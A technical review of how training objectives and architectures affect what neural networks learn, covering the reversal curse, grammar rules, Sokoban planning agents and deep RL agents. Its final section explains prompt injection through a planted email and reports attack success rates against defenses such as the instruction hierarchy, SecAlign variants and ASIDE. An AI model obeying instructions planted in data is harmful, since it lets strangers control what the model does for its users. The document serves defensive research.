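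| Attention | Training | Symbols | Nonsense words | Fictional celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Restore masked tokens | 100% | 60.2% | 86.4% |
| Full | Same, but never mask A | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Causal | Next token after a masked copy | 99.5% | 16.7% | 45.0% |
| Causal | Same, but never mask A | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first two rows have the same architecture and differ only in which tokens the loss scores, so full attention is not enough to learn the reversed fact. The model also has to practice predicting A from B. The difference between full and causal attention is harder to interpret because, on the last two sets of facts, the full-attention model was BERT, with 340 million parameters, and the causal one was Google's Gemma-3 4B. The masked copy also puts B before A, which gives the causal model practice in the reverse order.

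Coda-Forno and colleagues found that the internal activations for "A is ?" and "B is ?" were far apart, and concluded that models store the two directions separately. This is compatible with the theory of Jeon and colleagues, in which "A is ?" uses Y(B, A) and "B is ?" uses Y(A, B). The theory only requires "? is B" and "B is ?" to share an entry. It fits less well with a result from the symbol task, where the full-attention model did not succeed reliably when training masked only A, although that should be enough to raise Y(A, B).

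The reversal curse arises from the combination of causal attention, next-token prediction, and training data that state a fact in only one order. Masking tokens during training removes much of it, but how much depends on whether the architecture lets the model reuse what it learned from "A is B" when B comes first.

Jeon and colleagues attribute that reuse to random masking, full attention and values that don't depend on position, but they varied only the last one separately. A fuller test would train one network design on the same one-order facts with the same masked loss, once with full attention and once with causal attention. If the theory is right, the causal version would fail, because the masked word at the start of "? is B" cannot attend to B, which comes later. None of these studies reports that experiment. Lv and colleagues showed that causal attention is not an obstacle once training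 is over. They fine-tuned Llama models partly with attention in both directions and masked tokens, then switched back to causal attention for the test, and the models still answered 68% to 72% of the reversed questions. The same method barely helped when the training sentences gave the description first, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

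## Grammar: a property first credited to architecture and later traced to the objective

The tokens included in the loss can affect whether a model learns to reverse a fact. They also affect which grammatical rule a network learns from ambiguous examples, although researchers first attributed the learned rule to architecture.

### Two rules that fit the same examples

English speakers turn a statement into a yes/no question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "can" or "has", to the front. "The dog has slept" becomes "Has the dog slept?" A learner who sees only short examples could conclude that the rule is to move the first auxiliary, or to move the auxiliary of the main clause. The two rules give different results for "The dog that can bark has slept":

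- Moving the first auxiliary gives "Can the dog that bark has slept?"
- Moving the main auxiliary gives "Has the dog that can bark slept?"

Moving the first auxiliary is a linear rule because it depends only on word order, while moving the main auxiliary is a hierarchical rule because it depends on how words group into phrases. Children learn the hierarchical rule even though they probably hear very few sentences that contradict the linear one. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that people must therefore have an innate bias toward rules based on sentence structure.

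McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, tested which features of a neural network could produce such a bias. In some training examples the network has to copy a statement, and in others it has to turn a statement into a question. In the question examples, the subject never has a relative clause (a clause that describes a noun, such as "that can bark"), so both rules always give the right answer. The copying examples do include such subjects, so the network has seen them before the test.

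In the test, the network must form questions from sentences whose subject has a relative clause. The score is how often the question starts with the main auxiliary. Nearly all other answers start with the first auxiliary, so a score near zero means the network follows the linear rule.

### Why trees seemed necessary

McCoy and colleagues paired a recurrent encoder, which reads the statement, with a recurrent decoder, which produces the output. They tried simple recurrent units and two other types, GRU and LSTM, with gates that control what the network keeps in its state. They tested each type without attention, with attention based on position, and with attention based on content.

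Their second task was changing past-tense sentences to the present. In "my zebra by the yaks swam", the hierarchical rule makes the verb agree with its subject ("swims"), while the linear rule makes it agree with the nearest noun ("swim"). The table gives the share of test answers that fit the hierarchical rule, as the median of 100 runs.

| Network | Questions | Tense |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, position-based attention | 5% | 0% |
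| Simple unit, content-based attention | 64% | 0% |
| GRU, position-based attention | 78% | 0% |
| GRU, no attention | 1% | 4% |
| GRU, no attention, brackets marking phrases in the text | 35% | 0% |
| Tree-structured GRU, correct trees | 99% | 94% |
| Tree-structured GRU, incorrect trees | 5% | 7% |

Small details of the architecture had large effects on scores in the question task. For example, keeping the LSTM's memory values between −1 and 1, as a GRU does with its state, raised the LSTM's score from 5% to 43%. But no network that read words in order followed the hierarchical rule on both tasks.

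The tree-structured network did. It combines words into phrases along a parse tree, a diagram of the sentence's grammatical structure that the researchers supplied. It needed the correct trees, and marking the same structure with brackets in the text was not enough for an ordinary GRU. The tree structure produced only a preference, since both networks learned either rule when the training examples clearly supported it.

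McCoy and colleagues concluded that humanlike generalization may require an architecture with built-in syntactic structure, at least when a network learns from text alone. Petty and Frank (2021) and Mueller and colleagues (2022) then tested transformers and found that they followed the linear rule too.

### Longer training

*Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) argued that the earlier transformer studies had stopped training too soon, because they ended each run when accuracy on ordinary examples stopped improving. Murty and colleagues trained for 300,000 steps, and average accuracy on the question test rose from under 40% at the usual stopping point to between 80% and 90%. They named this late change structural grokking, after earlier experiments in which networks generalized long after fitting their training data.

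Depth also mattered. Murty and colleagues trained transformers with 2 to 10 layers. Most runs at intermediate depths eventually scored above 80%, but the shallowest and deepest networks rarely or never did. The earlier studies had used transformers with one to three layers or with twelve, which may partly explain their results.

But Murty and colleagues had also used a different training objective from the earlier studies, and did not discuss this as a possible cause.

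### Five objectives for the same task

In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) noticed this difference in training objectives and tested its effect. The earlier studies had used a sequence-to-sequence objective, which scores only the output, while Murty and colleagues had used language modeling, which scores every token of the input and the output. One training example turns "my walrus does move the dogs that do wait" into a question. The full sequence has 21 tokens, including punctuation and the marker used to request a question. Language modeling scores all 21, while the sequence-to-sequence objective scores only the 10 tokens of the question.

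Ahuja and colleagues trained transformers on the question task with five objectives, for 300,000 steps each. They also varied depth, width and the number of attention heads for every objective except language modeling. The table gives the results on English questions.

| Objective | What the loss scores | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Language modeling | Every token of statement and question | 76% |
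| Prefix language modeling | The question only | 60% at best |
| Sequence-to-sequence | The question only, using a separate encoder and decoder | Below 60% |
| Classification | Which auxiliary comes first | Below 60% |
| Filling in blanks | The places in the question where an auxiliary could go | Below 60% |

The most informative comparison is between language modeling and prefix language modeling. The version of prefix language modeling that reached 60% used causal attention, as language modeling did, so the two objectives differed only in whether the loss included the statement. The 60% came from a 12-layer network, in which three of five runs were perfect. No run with the other three objectives was perfect.

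The advantage of language modeling was less clear on other tasks. It was the only objective that did well on all five tasks, which included forming German questions and turning active sentences into passive ones. But prefix language modeling matched it on those two with some network sizes. The sequence-to-sequence objective scored about as well on the tense task, probably through the shortcut of making the verb agree with the first noun, which is always the subject in that test. Ahuja and colleagues found much less evidence of tree-like computation in the network trained with this objective than in the language model.

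A two-layer GRU, one of the architectures from the original study, learned the hierarchical rule for questions when trained with language modeling, but not with the sequence-to-sequence objective. A network therefore doesn't need a built-in parse tree to learn this rule.

### What the first study had held fixed

McCoy and colleagues trained over 3,500 networks with many different architectures, all with a sequence-to-sequence objective. Their finding about trees was sound for that objective, but they drew a conclusion about architecture in general. The transformer studies of 2021 and 2022 seemed to confirm that conclusion, but they used the same objective, so they provided no evidence that the objective didn't matter.

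This is the pitfall of testing too few losses, on a larger scale than in the linear example at the start of this report. Testing too few architectures can also mislead. Ahuja and colleagues varied the objective widely, but only with transformers and one recurrent network. They did not train LSTMs or tree-structured networks with language modeling, so it is unclear how many architectures would learn the hierarchical rule with that objective.

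### Why scoring every token might help

Ahuja and colleagues suggest that the hierarchical rule is the simpler one for a network that has to predict whole sentences. To test this, they compared grammars, sets of rules that can generate the training sentences, using Bayes' rule:

p(grammar | data) ∝ p(data | grammar) · p(grammar).

The first factor measures how well the grammar fits the data. The second is higher for grammars with fewer symbols and rules. They did this for a simpler task, choosing the right verb form in a present-tense sentence, with two training sets. One had 120 sentence types, such as "determiner, singular noun, verb", and the other had 12. The table gives logarithms, so the best grammar has the total closest to zero.

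| Grammar | Simplicity, 120 types | Fit, 120 types | Total, 120 types | Total, 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | −1006 | −203 |
| Linear | −619 | −616 | −1235 | −220 |
| List of memorized sentence types | −4567 | −574 | −5141 | −311 |
| Any word type can follow any other | −58 | −2297 | −2355 | −172 |

With 120 types, the linear grammar fits slightly better but needs 63 rules, while the hierarchical grammar needs 38. A hierarchical grammar can describe a noun phrase once and reuse it for subjects and objects, which a linear grammar can't do. With only 12 types there is less to reuse, and the grammar that allows any order has the best combined score for fit and size.

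Transformers trained with language modeling behaved accordingly. After training on 120 types, they chose the verb form that fits the hierarchical rule almost 100% of the time. After training on 12 types, they chose it about half the time, which shows no preference for either rule. The ranking of the hierarchical and linear grammars stayed the same when the researchers changed how heavily they penalized complexity.

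Ahuja and colleagues describe this as a correlation and do not claim that transformers contain such grammars. The calculation also compares two datasets under one objective, so it doesn't directly test why the other objectives fail.

The copying examples may offer a more concrete explanation. To predict "does" in "my walrus by the yaks does read", the network must connect the verb to "walrus" rather than the nearer "yaks". Language modeling scores that prediction as the network reads the statement, but if the loss scores only the output, the network can copy "does" from the input without identifying its subject. Consistent with this, removing the copying examples greatly reduced the language models' accuracy on questions, although it made little difference on the tense task.

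### The same objective with different sentences

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, kept language modeling and the transformer fixed and changed only the copying examples. They distinguished two kinds of sentence:

- In a center-embedded sentence, a relative clause separates the subject from its verb, as in "The dog that can bark has slept".
- In a right-branching sentence, the extra clause comes at the end, as in "The man has seen the dog that can bark".

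They trained 50 networks on each version of the data, using different random seeds for the initial weights and the order of the examples. Every network failed to learn the hierarchical rule when the copying examples were all right-branching or when there were none, but the networks strongly favored the rule when the copying examples were all center-embedded. Language modeling is therefore not sufficient without center-embedded examples. McCoy and colleagues had also included center-embedded copying examples, so these aren't sufficient without a suitable objective.

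With a mixture of sentences, the result depended heavily on the random seed. In some runs, accuracy on the test questions kept swinging throughout training. The runs that settled ended near either 100% or 0%, even with the same data, architecture and objective. Training loss and accuracy on ordinary examples were nearly the same in every run, so neither indicated which rule a network had learned.

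The variety of sentence structures in the training data also mattered. Qin and colleagues counted the distinct structures among center-embedded copying examples. With fewer than 5, networks memorized the structures they had seen. Training was unstable with between 5 and 20, and with 50 or more the networks reliably learned the hierarchical rule.

One network can contain both the hierarchical rule and the linear one. Ahuja and colleagues took a partly trained transformer that scored 30% on the question test and switched off selected attention heads. Switching off one set left a subnetwork that scored 100%, and switching off another left one that scored 0%. They could still find both subnetworks late in training. After they added 10,000 training examples that fit only the hierarchical rule, they could no longer find a subnetwork that followed the linear rule.

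### Architecture with the objective fixed

Architecture still makes a difference under language modeling. In *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, DuSell and Cotterell (2025) trained small transformers on language modeling and replaced some attention layers with a stack, a memory in which the last item added is the first removed. A stack suits nested clauses because the network can store the main subject, process the relative clause, and then retrieve the subject. Their best version tracks many possible parses at once and is trained without parse trees.

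| Transformer | First word correct | Whole question correct |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 64.5% | 0.5% |
| One stack layer | 73.2% | 31.8% |
| Two stack layers | 86.2% | 19.1% |

These scores are averages of five runs, which varied widely. The last column shows that a standard transformer almost never produced the correct question, even though it often started with the right auxiliary, which is what the usual measure checks. Each score is the probability of a correct answer when the network samples its output, a stricter test than checking only its most likely answer.

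DuSell and Cotterell stopped training when the loss on held-out examples stopped improving, so the standard transformer might have done better with the longer training that Murty and colleagues used. The stack also did not make the networks follow hierarchical rules in general. On a version of the tense task, one stack layer raised accuracy from 14.5% to 41.6%, but the network still followed the linear rule more often.

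### Larger models and natural text

At larger scale, building sentence structure into attention seems to bring little benefit. *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) trained models with up to one billion parameters to write each sentence together with its parse tree. In some of the models, attention also followed the tree, but those with ordinary causal attention did as well or better on grammar tests and other tasks. Predicting the tree was apparently enough for these models, whereas brackets in the text had not been enough for the GRU of McCoy and colleagues.

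Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers and LSTMs on text closer to what children hear, including transcribed speech and simple stories. After only 10 million words, both did better than chance on a set of grammar tests that includes question formation. In these tests, a model has to give the grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one, which is easier than producing a question. The text was not fully ambiguous, since about 0.22% of it directly supported the hierarchical rule for questions. The models needed more text than children do to reach similar accuracy. Yang and colleagues also tried adding three inductive biases based on theories of human learning, which improved the models' grammar in general, but each helped with only some of the tested constructions.

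## Reinforcement learning agents: the same reward, different behavior by depth and recurrence

The networks in the grammar experiments learned from sentences researchers chose, but a reinforcement learning agent produces much of its own training data, because its actions determine what it sees next. Its architecture can therefore affect both what it experiences and what it learns from it.

### Planning without a planning algorithm

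In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes through a small maze onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. A program can avoid such mistakes with a planning algorithm, which uses a model of the game to simulate moves and compare where they lead. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) tested whether agents could learn to plan without such an algorithm. The agents gained 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box they pushed onto a target. They lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step.

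The most successful network was the DRC, short for deep repeated ConvLSTM. Its memory is a grid that matches the board, with 32 numbers per square in each layer. Each layer updates a square's numbers mainly from those of nearby squares, using the same weights everywhere on the board. DRC(3,3) has three layers, runs all of them three times before each move, and carries its memory over to the next move.

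The table gives the share of new levels that each network solved after 20 million and one billion steps of training.

| Network | Structure | 20 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | Grid-shaped memory, repeated layers | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | Convolutional layers with residual connections, no memory | 14% | 96% |
| CNN | Convolutional layers, no memory | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | Simulates future moves with a learned model of the game | 21% | 84% |
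| LSTM(3,3) | Memory without a grid, repeated layers | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | Layers arranged like a search tree | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | Layers arranged like a classic planning algorithm | 12% | 56% |

The reward and the levels were the same for every network. The three networks with a built-in structure for planning did worse than ordinary convolutional ones, although one of them, VIN, was also much smaller than the rest.

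The ResNet's final score is close to the DRC's, but the gap widens on harder levels. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained both networks again for two billion steps. The DRC solved 99.3% of ordinary levels and the ResNet solved 97.9%. On medium-difficulty levels, the DRC solved 76.6% and the ResNet 59.4%. The ResNet had more than twice as many weights, so size doesn't explain the DRC's advantage.

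Memory alone doesn't explain it either, since the LSTM also had memory. Repetition isn't essential. Guez and colleagues found that a network with nine DRC layers run once learned more slowly at first than one with three layers run three times, but ended at a similar level. When they trained both on medium-difficulty levels, the nine-layer network did slightly better (94% against 91.5%). A single layer run nine times did worse than both.

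Guez and colleagues defined planning by its effects on behavior. They expected a planner to cope with new situations, learn from limited data and benefit from extra time, and DRC(3,3) did all three. After training on levels with four boxes, its success rate fell by only 3.5 points on levels with seven, compared with 18.5 points for DRC(1,1), which has one layer and runs it once. When trained on only 10,000 different levels, DRC(3,3) scored 6.5 points lower on new levels than on training levels, while DRC(1,1) scored 33.5 points lower. To test extra time, the researchers made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. This raised the DRC's success on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%, but didn't help a simple LSTM.

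### Finding the plan and changing it

Extra time could help a network even if it doesn't plan, so Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a DRC(3,3) agent. They used linear probes, simple classifiers that predict something from a network's internal numbers. For each square, one probe predicted the direction, if any, in which the agent would next push a box off it, and another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it.

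Bush and colleagues scored the probes by F1, which combines the share of a probe's predictions that are right with the share of real cases it finds, and is 1 for a perfect probe. For the four push directions, probes that read a 3×3 patch of the second layer's memory scored 0.93 to 0.94, while probes that read the same patch of the board scored only 0.40 to 0.42, so the network had already computed much of what it would do. When the agent had to stand still for five steps, the probes' predictions improved with each pass through the layers.

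Accurate predictions don't prove that the agent uses this information. Bush and colleagues therefore built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally chose the short one. The routes were for the agent itself in some levels and for a box in others. They shifted the agent's memory toward the probe's pattern for "never" at squares on the short route, and toward the pattern for the direction they wanted at the start of the long route. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, compared with how often it did so after random changes of similar size.

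| Change to the memory | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random change | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's path | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's path, random change | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The agent also began to form plans at about the same point in training as it began to benefit from extra time to think. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent after every million steps for the first 50 million. Copies whose plans the probes could read more accurately tended to solve more additional levels when given extra time. This is only a correlation, but it supports the results from altering the plans.

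*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how a DRC(3,3) builds a plan. Each of the network's three layers has 32 channels, and a channel holds one number for every square. The researchers classified 59 of the 96 channels as path channels, most of which stand for a direction. A high value in a "right" channel means a box or the agent will move right from that square. When they erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%.

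The plan develops in stages:

1. The network marks a few squares next to each box and each target.
2. Its weights extend these marks square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, until the two ends meet.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it.
4. If two paths for the same box compete, the one with higher values suppresses the other.

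This process depends on the architecture. The network applies the same weights at every square, so it can learn once how a push to the right changes a box's position and use that anywhere on the board. Repeating the layers extends the path, and the memory preserves it between moves. After Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, an agent trained only on 10×10 boards solved a 40×40 level.

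### What a network without memory cannot gain

Bush and colleagues also found evidence of plans in DRCs with other numbers of layers and repetitions, and in a ResNet. The DRC with one layer run nine times solved only 0.8% more medium-difficulty levels after standing still for five extra steps.

Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that a probe could predict the directions of future pushes about as well from a ResNet (F1 score of 0.845) as from a DRC (0.864). But the ResNet has no memory, so it has to recompute its plan at every move. Its plan improved from layer to layer within a forward pass but not over the course of a level.

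Because of this difference, the DRC sometimes walks in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing, and present evidence that it gives the network time to improve its plan. Plans were worse than usual when the agent began to pace, and then improved about 60% faster than at comparable moments in other levels. Making the agent stand still for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles.

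Another experiment changed the reward but kept the same architecture. The original agent had no way to wait, so new agents were trained with a waiting action and different penalties for using it. The penalty for a step was always 0.1, while the penalty for waiting ranged from 0.05 to 0.1. Agents with a lower waiting penalty waited more and walked in circles less, but the total time spent on the two stayed roughly constant. The agents solved between 60% and 70% of levels.

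Within this narrow range, the reward affected how the agents gained time to think but hardly affected how much time they took. Taufeeque and colleagues did not test penalties high enough to outweigh the benefit of thinking longer. A ResNet could also learn to walk in circles if it were rewarded for doing so, but the extra time would not improve its plan under any reward, because it computes the same output whenever it sees the same board.

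### Deeper networks and a simulated humanoid

In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) mainly varied the number of layers. Reinforcement learning networks that control simulated bodies usually have two to five layers. Wang and colleagues trained networks with 4 to 64 layers on ten tasks, and up to 1,024 layers on one of them. In each task, a simulated robot arm, four-legged "ant" or humanoid has to reach a goal.

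They used contrastive reinforcement learning, which needs no reward function. One network, the critic, learns to judge which goals an action leads toward, and a second network learns to choose actions that the critic scores highly. For each action in the agent's past attempts, the critic scores a state that the agent reached later in the same attempt, along with states from other attempts. Its loss is

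−log( e^f(g) / Σⱼ e^f(gⱼ) ),

where f is the critic's score, g is the state the agent really reached, and the sum runs over all the candidates. If the critic gives the right state a score of 2 and two wrong ones a score of 0, it assigns the right one a probability of 79%, and the loss is 0.24. The critic is therefore learning a classification task.

Wang and colleagues used this loss at every depth. The table gives the average number of steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spent near its goal in some of the tasks.

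| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, pushing an object (easy) | 308 | 762 | 2.5× |
| Ant, hardest maze | 215 | 387 | 1.8× |
| Ant, big maze | 61 | 441 | 7.3× |
| Humanoid, open ground | 12.6 | 649 | 52× |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3.2 | 159 | 50× |
| Humanoid, big maze | 0.06 | 59 | 1,051× |

The largest ratios arise because the shallow networks scored almost nothing, so the way the humanoid moved is more informative. It fell over or threw itself toward the goal with 4 layers but walked upright with 16. In the U-shaped maze, where a wall blocks the direct path, a 64-layer agent struggled and collapsed on the ground, while a 256-layer agent learned to vault the wall or sit on it and wriggle across. Scores often jumped at a particular depth instead of rising steadily, and that depth differed between tasks.

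Depth mattered more than the number of weights. In three tasks, a network with 8 layers of 256 units did better than one with 4 layers of 2,048. But extra layers alone were not enough. The networks also had residual connections and layer normalization, and they performed much worse without the normalization. Replacing their activation function, Swish, with ReLU also reduced the benefit of depth. Deeper agents also took longer to train, with 64 layers taking about 11 hours on open ground and 4 layers taking 1.5 hours.

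To find out why depth helped, Wang and colleagues trained a deep and a shallow network on the same experience, collected by a third network. When the collector was deep, the deep learner did much better than the shallow one, so better data was not the only reason for the gains. When the collector was shallow, both learners did badly. A deep network therefore needs the wider range of experience that a deep agent collects, and someone comparing the networks on a fixed dataset could easily miss this.

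### The same depth under other objectives

Wang and colleagues also tried deeper networks with other training methods. SAC and TD3, two standard algorithms, train the critic to predict future reward, partly from its own estimate for the next step. Hindsight replay, an addition to such algorithms, treats a failed attempt as a success at reaching wherever the agent ended up. Goal-conditioned cloning trains the agent to imitate the actions that previously led it to a given state.

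| Training method | Effect of more than 4 layers |
|---|---|
| Contrastive, agent collects its own data | Higher scores on all ten tasks |
| SAC, with or without hindsight replay | No gain, or a loss |
| TD3 with hindsight replay | No gain, or a loss |
| Goal-conditioned cloning | Clear gain on one arm task, no success on some others |
| Contrastive, fixed dataset | Large loss on two of three tasks, small gain on the third |

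Depth therefore helps when the agent trains with the contrastive objective and collects its own data, and the benefit mostly disappears when either condition changes. Wang and colleagues suggest, as earlier work had, that classification losses may suit large networks better, but they did not isolate the effect of the loss from the other differences between the algorithms.

Changing the objective could also make up for a lack of depth. In the two humanoid mazes, SAC agents with networks of standard size learned faster at first than the deep contrastive agents and ended at about the same level. The contrastive results alone therefore don't show that these mazes require a deep network.

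### Capability or disposition

One could object that the training objective still determines what these agents try to do, and that the better architectures only made them more capable of doing it. This distinction matters because alignment depends heavily on disposition, meaning what a system tends to do when it could also do something else. A humanoid that throws itself at its goal may simply be unable to walk, in which case its behavior doesn't show a disposition.

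Much of the evidence fits this view, since solve rates and time spent near a goal measure capability. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) also found that ResNets and DRCs with similar success on easier levels had similar success on harder ones, so recurrence may mainly have helped the DRC reach a given level of skill sooner.

Some differences that look like preferences may be estimation errors. In one ant maze, the agent has to start by moving away from the goal. Wang and colleagues found that a 4-layer critic gave high scores to positions close to the goal in a straight line, even with a wall in between, while a 64-layer critic's scores followed the corridor. A poor estimate of the route could make the shallow agent look as if it prefers being near the goal to reaching it.

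To show that architectures differ in disposition, researchers would have to compare equally capable agents. They could first train each architecture directly on two behaviors, to confirm that it can produce both. They could then train new agents with a reward that favors neither, and see which behavior each architecture adopts across many random seeds. The shallow humanoid has not passed the first step. It still did badly when it learned from a deep agent's experience, but it learned through the contrastive loss, not by copying the deep agent's movements. There may be weights that would let it walk but that this training doesn't find.

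Pacing is closer to a disposition than an ability, because a DRC and a ResNet can both walk in circles. But the DRC does so because it has an ability that the ResNet lacks. An architecture that adds an ability can change which behavior earns the most reward, so its effects on ability and disposition are hard to separate completely.

The DRC's choice between routes is the best candidate for a disposition. Taufeeque and colleagues used a training reward that subtracts 0.1 for every step, so a shorter route is worth more. But they found that the values in the path channels don't reflect a route's length, and that the agent chooses whichever route connects to the target first. Suppose a box has one route of four squares and another of eight, and the network extends each path by one square from both ends every time it runs its layers. The short route connects after two runs and the long one after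 four, so the agent usually takes the short one.

Taufeeque and colleagues used this mechanism to make the agent take the longer of two routes. The agent could take either route, so its choice reflects how the network builds plans as well as what the reward favors. They regard the agent as a learned optimizer whose values differ harmlessly from its training reward. They found similar planning mechanisms in four more DRCs trained from different random seeds, but that doesn't show how much of the habit comes from the architecture. Evidence for the architecture's role would be a ResNet with the same solve rate choosing differently on the same levels.

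## Telling instructions from data: training a rule or building it into the input

A language model can obey the sentence "Send me the report" or translate it into French. Because it can do both, its choice when it finds that sentence in a document reflects a disposition, which most of the reinforcement learning experiments could not show. Developers have tried to change this disposition through the training objective and through the architecture, and several studies from 2026 compare the two approaches.

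### Why a model can mistake a document for an order

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarize the week's messages. The model receives the request and the messages as a single sequence of tokens. The word "send" has the same embedding (the list of numbers that represents a token at the input) whether the user or a stranger wrote it, so the model has to work out from context which text to treat as instructions. If it gets this wrong, a stranger's email can control the assistant, a failure researchers call prompt injection.

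Instruction-data separation is a model's ability to follow text it receives as instructions and to process text it receives as data without obeying it. Applications usually separate messages with special tokens that ordinary text cannot contain. But these tokens mark only where each message begins and ends, as Penman (2026) points out in *Semantic Overlays*, and everything in between is ordinary text.

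### Training models to rank their instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), by Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, proposed an early remedy based on training. They compared language models to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. They ranked the system message first, the user second, and the output of tools such as web search last. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one. They trained GPT-3.5 to do this on artificial conflicts, with supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the idea to five levels, with a loss that depends on how serious a violation is.

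OpenAI still uses this approach. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini with reinforcement learning on simple rules, such as including a certain word in every answer. During training, a second model wrote lower-ranked messages that conflicted with the rule, and a short program checked whether GPT-5-Mini still followed the rule. Average robustness on 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Human testers who could adapt their attempts succeeded against the original model on 36.2% of tasks and against the retrained one on 11.7%.

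How much helpfulness the model lost depended on the training examples. When Guo and colleagues left out the examples that penalize needless refusals, robustness rose slightly further, to 95.7%, but average helpfulness on safety tests was 61.3% instead of 77.3%. Even with those examples, the model won 66% of chat comparisons against OpenAI's older o1, down from 71%.

Another method, introduced in *SecAlign* (2024), trains on pairs of responses. Each example contains an instruction, a document with a second instruction planted in it, and two answers. The preferred answer follows the real instruction and the rejected one follows the planted instruction. The loss, called direct preference optimization, is

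−log σ(β · [Δ(preferred) − Δ(rejected)]),

where Δ is the change in an answer's log-probability since training began, σ is the sigmoid function and β is a constant, often 0.1. At the start both changes are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the preferred answer's log-probability by 5 and lowers the rejected one's by 15, the loss falls to 0.13.

*Meta-SecAlign* (2025) reduced side effects by using the model's own answers as training targets and varying the position of the planted instruction. It is weak against attackers who adapt to the defense. *SecOPD* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded 94.0% of the time against a Qwen3.6-27B model trained with Meta-SecAlign, and 9.0% of the time against one trained with SecOPD, which gives the model finer-grained feedback. The two methods performed almost the same (5.5% and 4.7%) on AgentDojo, a test for agents that use tools. *SecPO*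 (2026) generates new planted instructions to attack the model as it trains. Training a model with eight billion parameters this way took 18 hours on 16 H200 GPUs.

None of these methods changes the forward pass, so training alone can make a large difference to this disposition.

### Marking data at the input

The architectural remedies give each token a role label. The application supplies the label, so an email client can mark every email as data, and nothing written in an email can change its label. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) learns one vector for each role and adds it to the embedding of every token with that role.

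*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) instead rotates the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees and leaves those of instruction tokens unchanged. The rotation turns each pair of numbers (x₁, x₂) in the embedding into (−x₂, x₁). The table applies both methods to two made-up tokens, with (0.5, −1) as the segment vector for data.

| Token | As an instruction | As data, segment embedding | As data, ASIDE |
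|---|---|---|---|
| "send" | (3, 1) | (3.5, 0) | (−1, 3) |
| "mail" | (2, 2) | (2.5, 1) | (−2, 2) |

The rotated "send" has the same length as the original and is at a right angle to it, because 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. Multiplying the two words' numbers pairwise and adding gives 8 both before and after the rotation, so data tokens keep the similarities that the model learned in pretraining. The rotation is fixed and adds no weights.

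### The same training with three kinds of input

Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six pretrained models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families in three versions: plain, with segment embeddings, and with ASIDE. Every version used the same loss and the same 51,800 ordinary examples of instructions, inputs and answers, with no planted instructions. They chose each version's learning rate and batch size by its loss on held-out examples. The plain version is a fair baseline because it also had special tokens around each block and a prompt explaining which block was which.

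The main test, SEP, has 9,160 cases, which add an unrelated instruction either to the real instructions or to the data. Utility is how often the model follows the extra instruction when it is among the real instructions. Separation is how often the model ignores the extra instruction when it is in the data, counting only the cases where the model follows it among the real instructions. The table gives results for four of the models.

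| Model | Separation, plain | Separation, segment embedding | Separation, ASIDE | Utility, plain | Utility, ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7% | 68.5% | 81.0% | 38.8% | 39.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3% | 62.2% | 80.9% | 60.3% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8% | 41.9% | 64.1% | 71.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3% | 34.7% | 71.4% | 58.9% | 66.3% |

Separation also improved in the other two models, but their utility on this test fell, from 70.3% to 63.0% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 45.0% to 25.3% in Mistral 7B, which had the largest gain in separation (44.1 points). Zverev and colleagues attribute Mistral's drop to the test being brittle, because Mistral's score on AlpacaEval, which uses another model to rate the quality of answers, rose slightly. ASIDE scored within three points of plain fine-tuning on AlpacaEval for all six models, but 1 to 8 points below segment embeddings.

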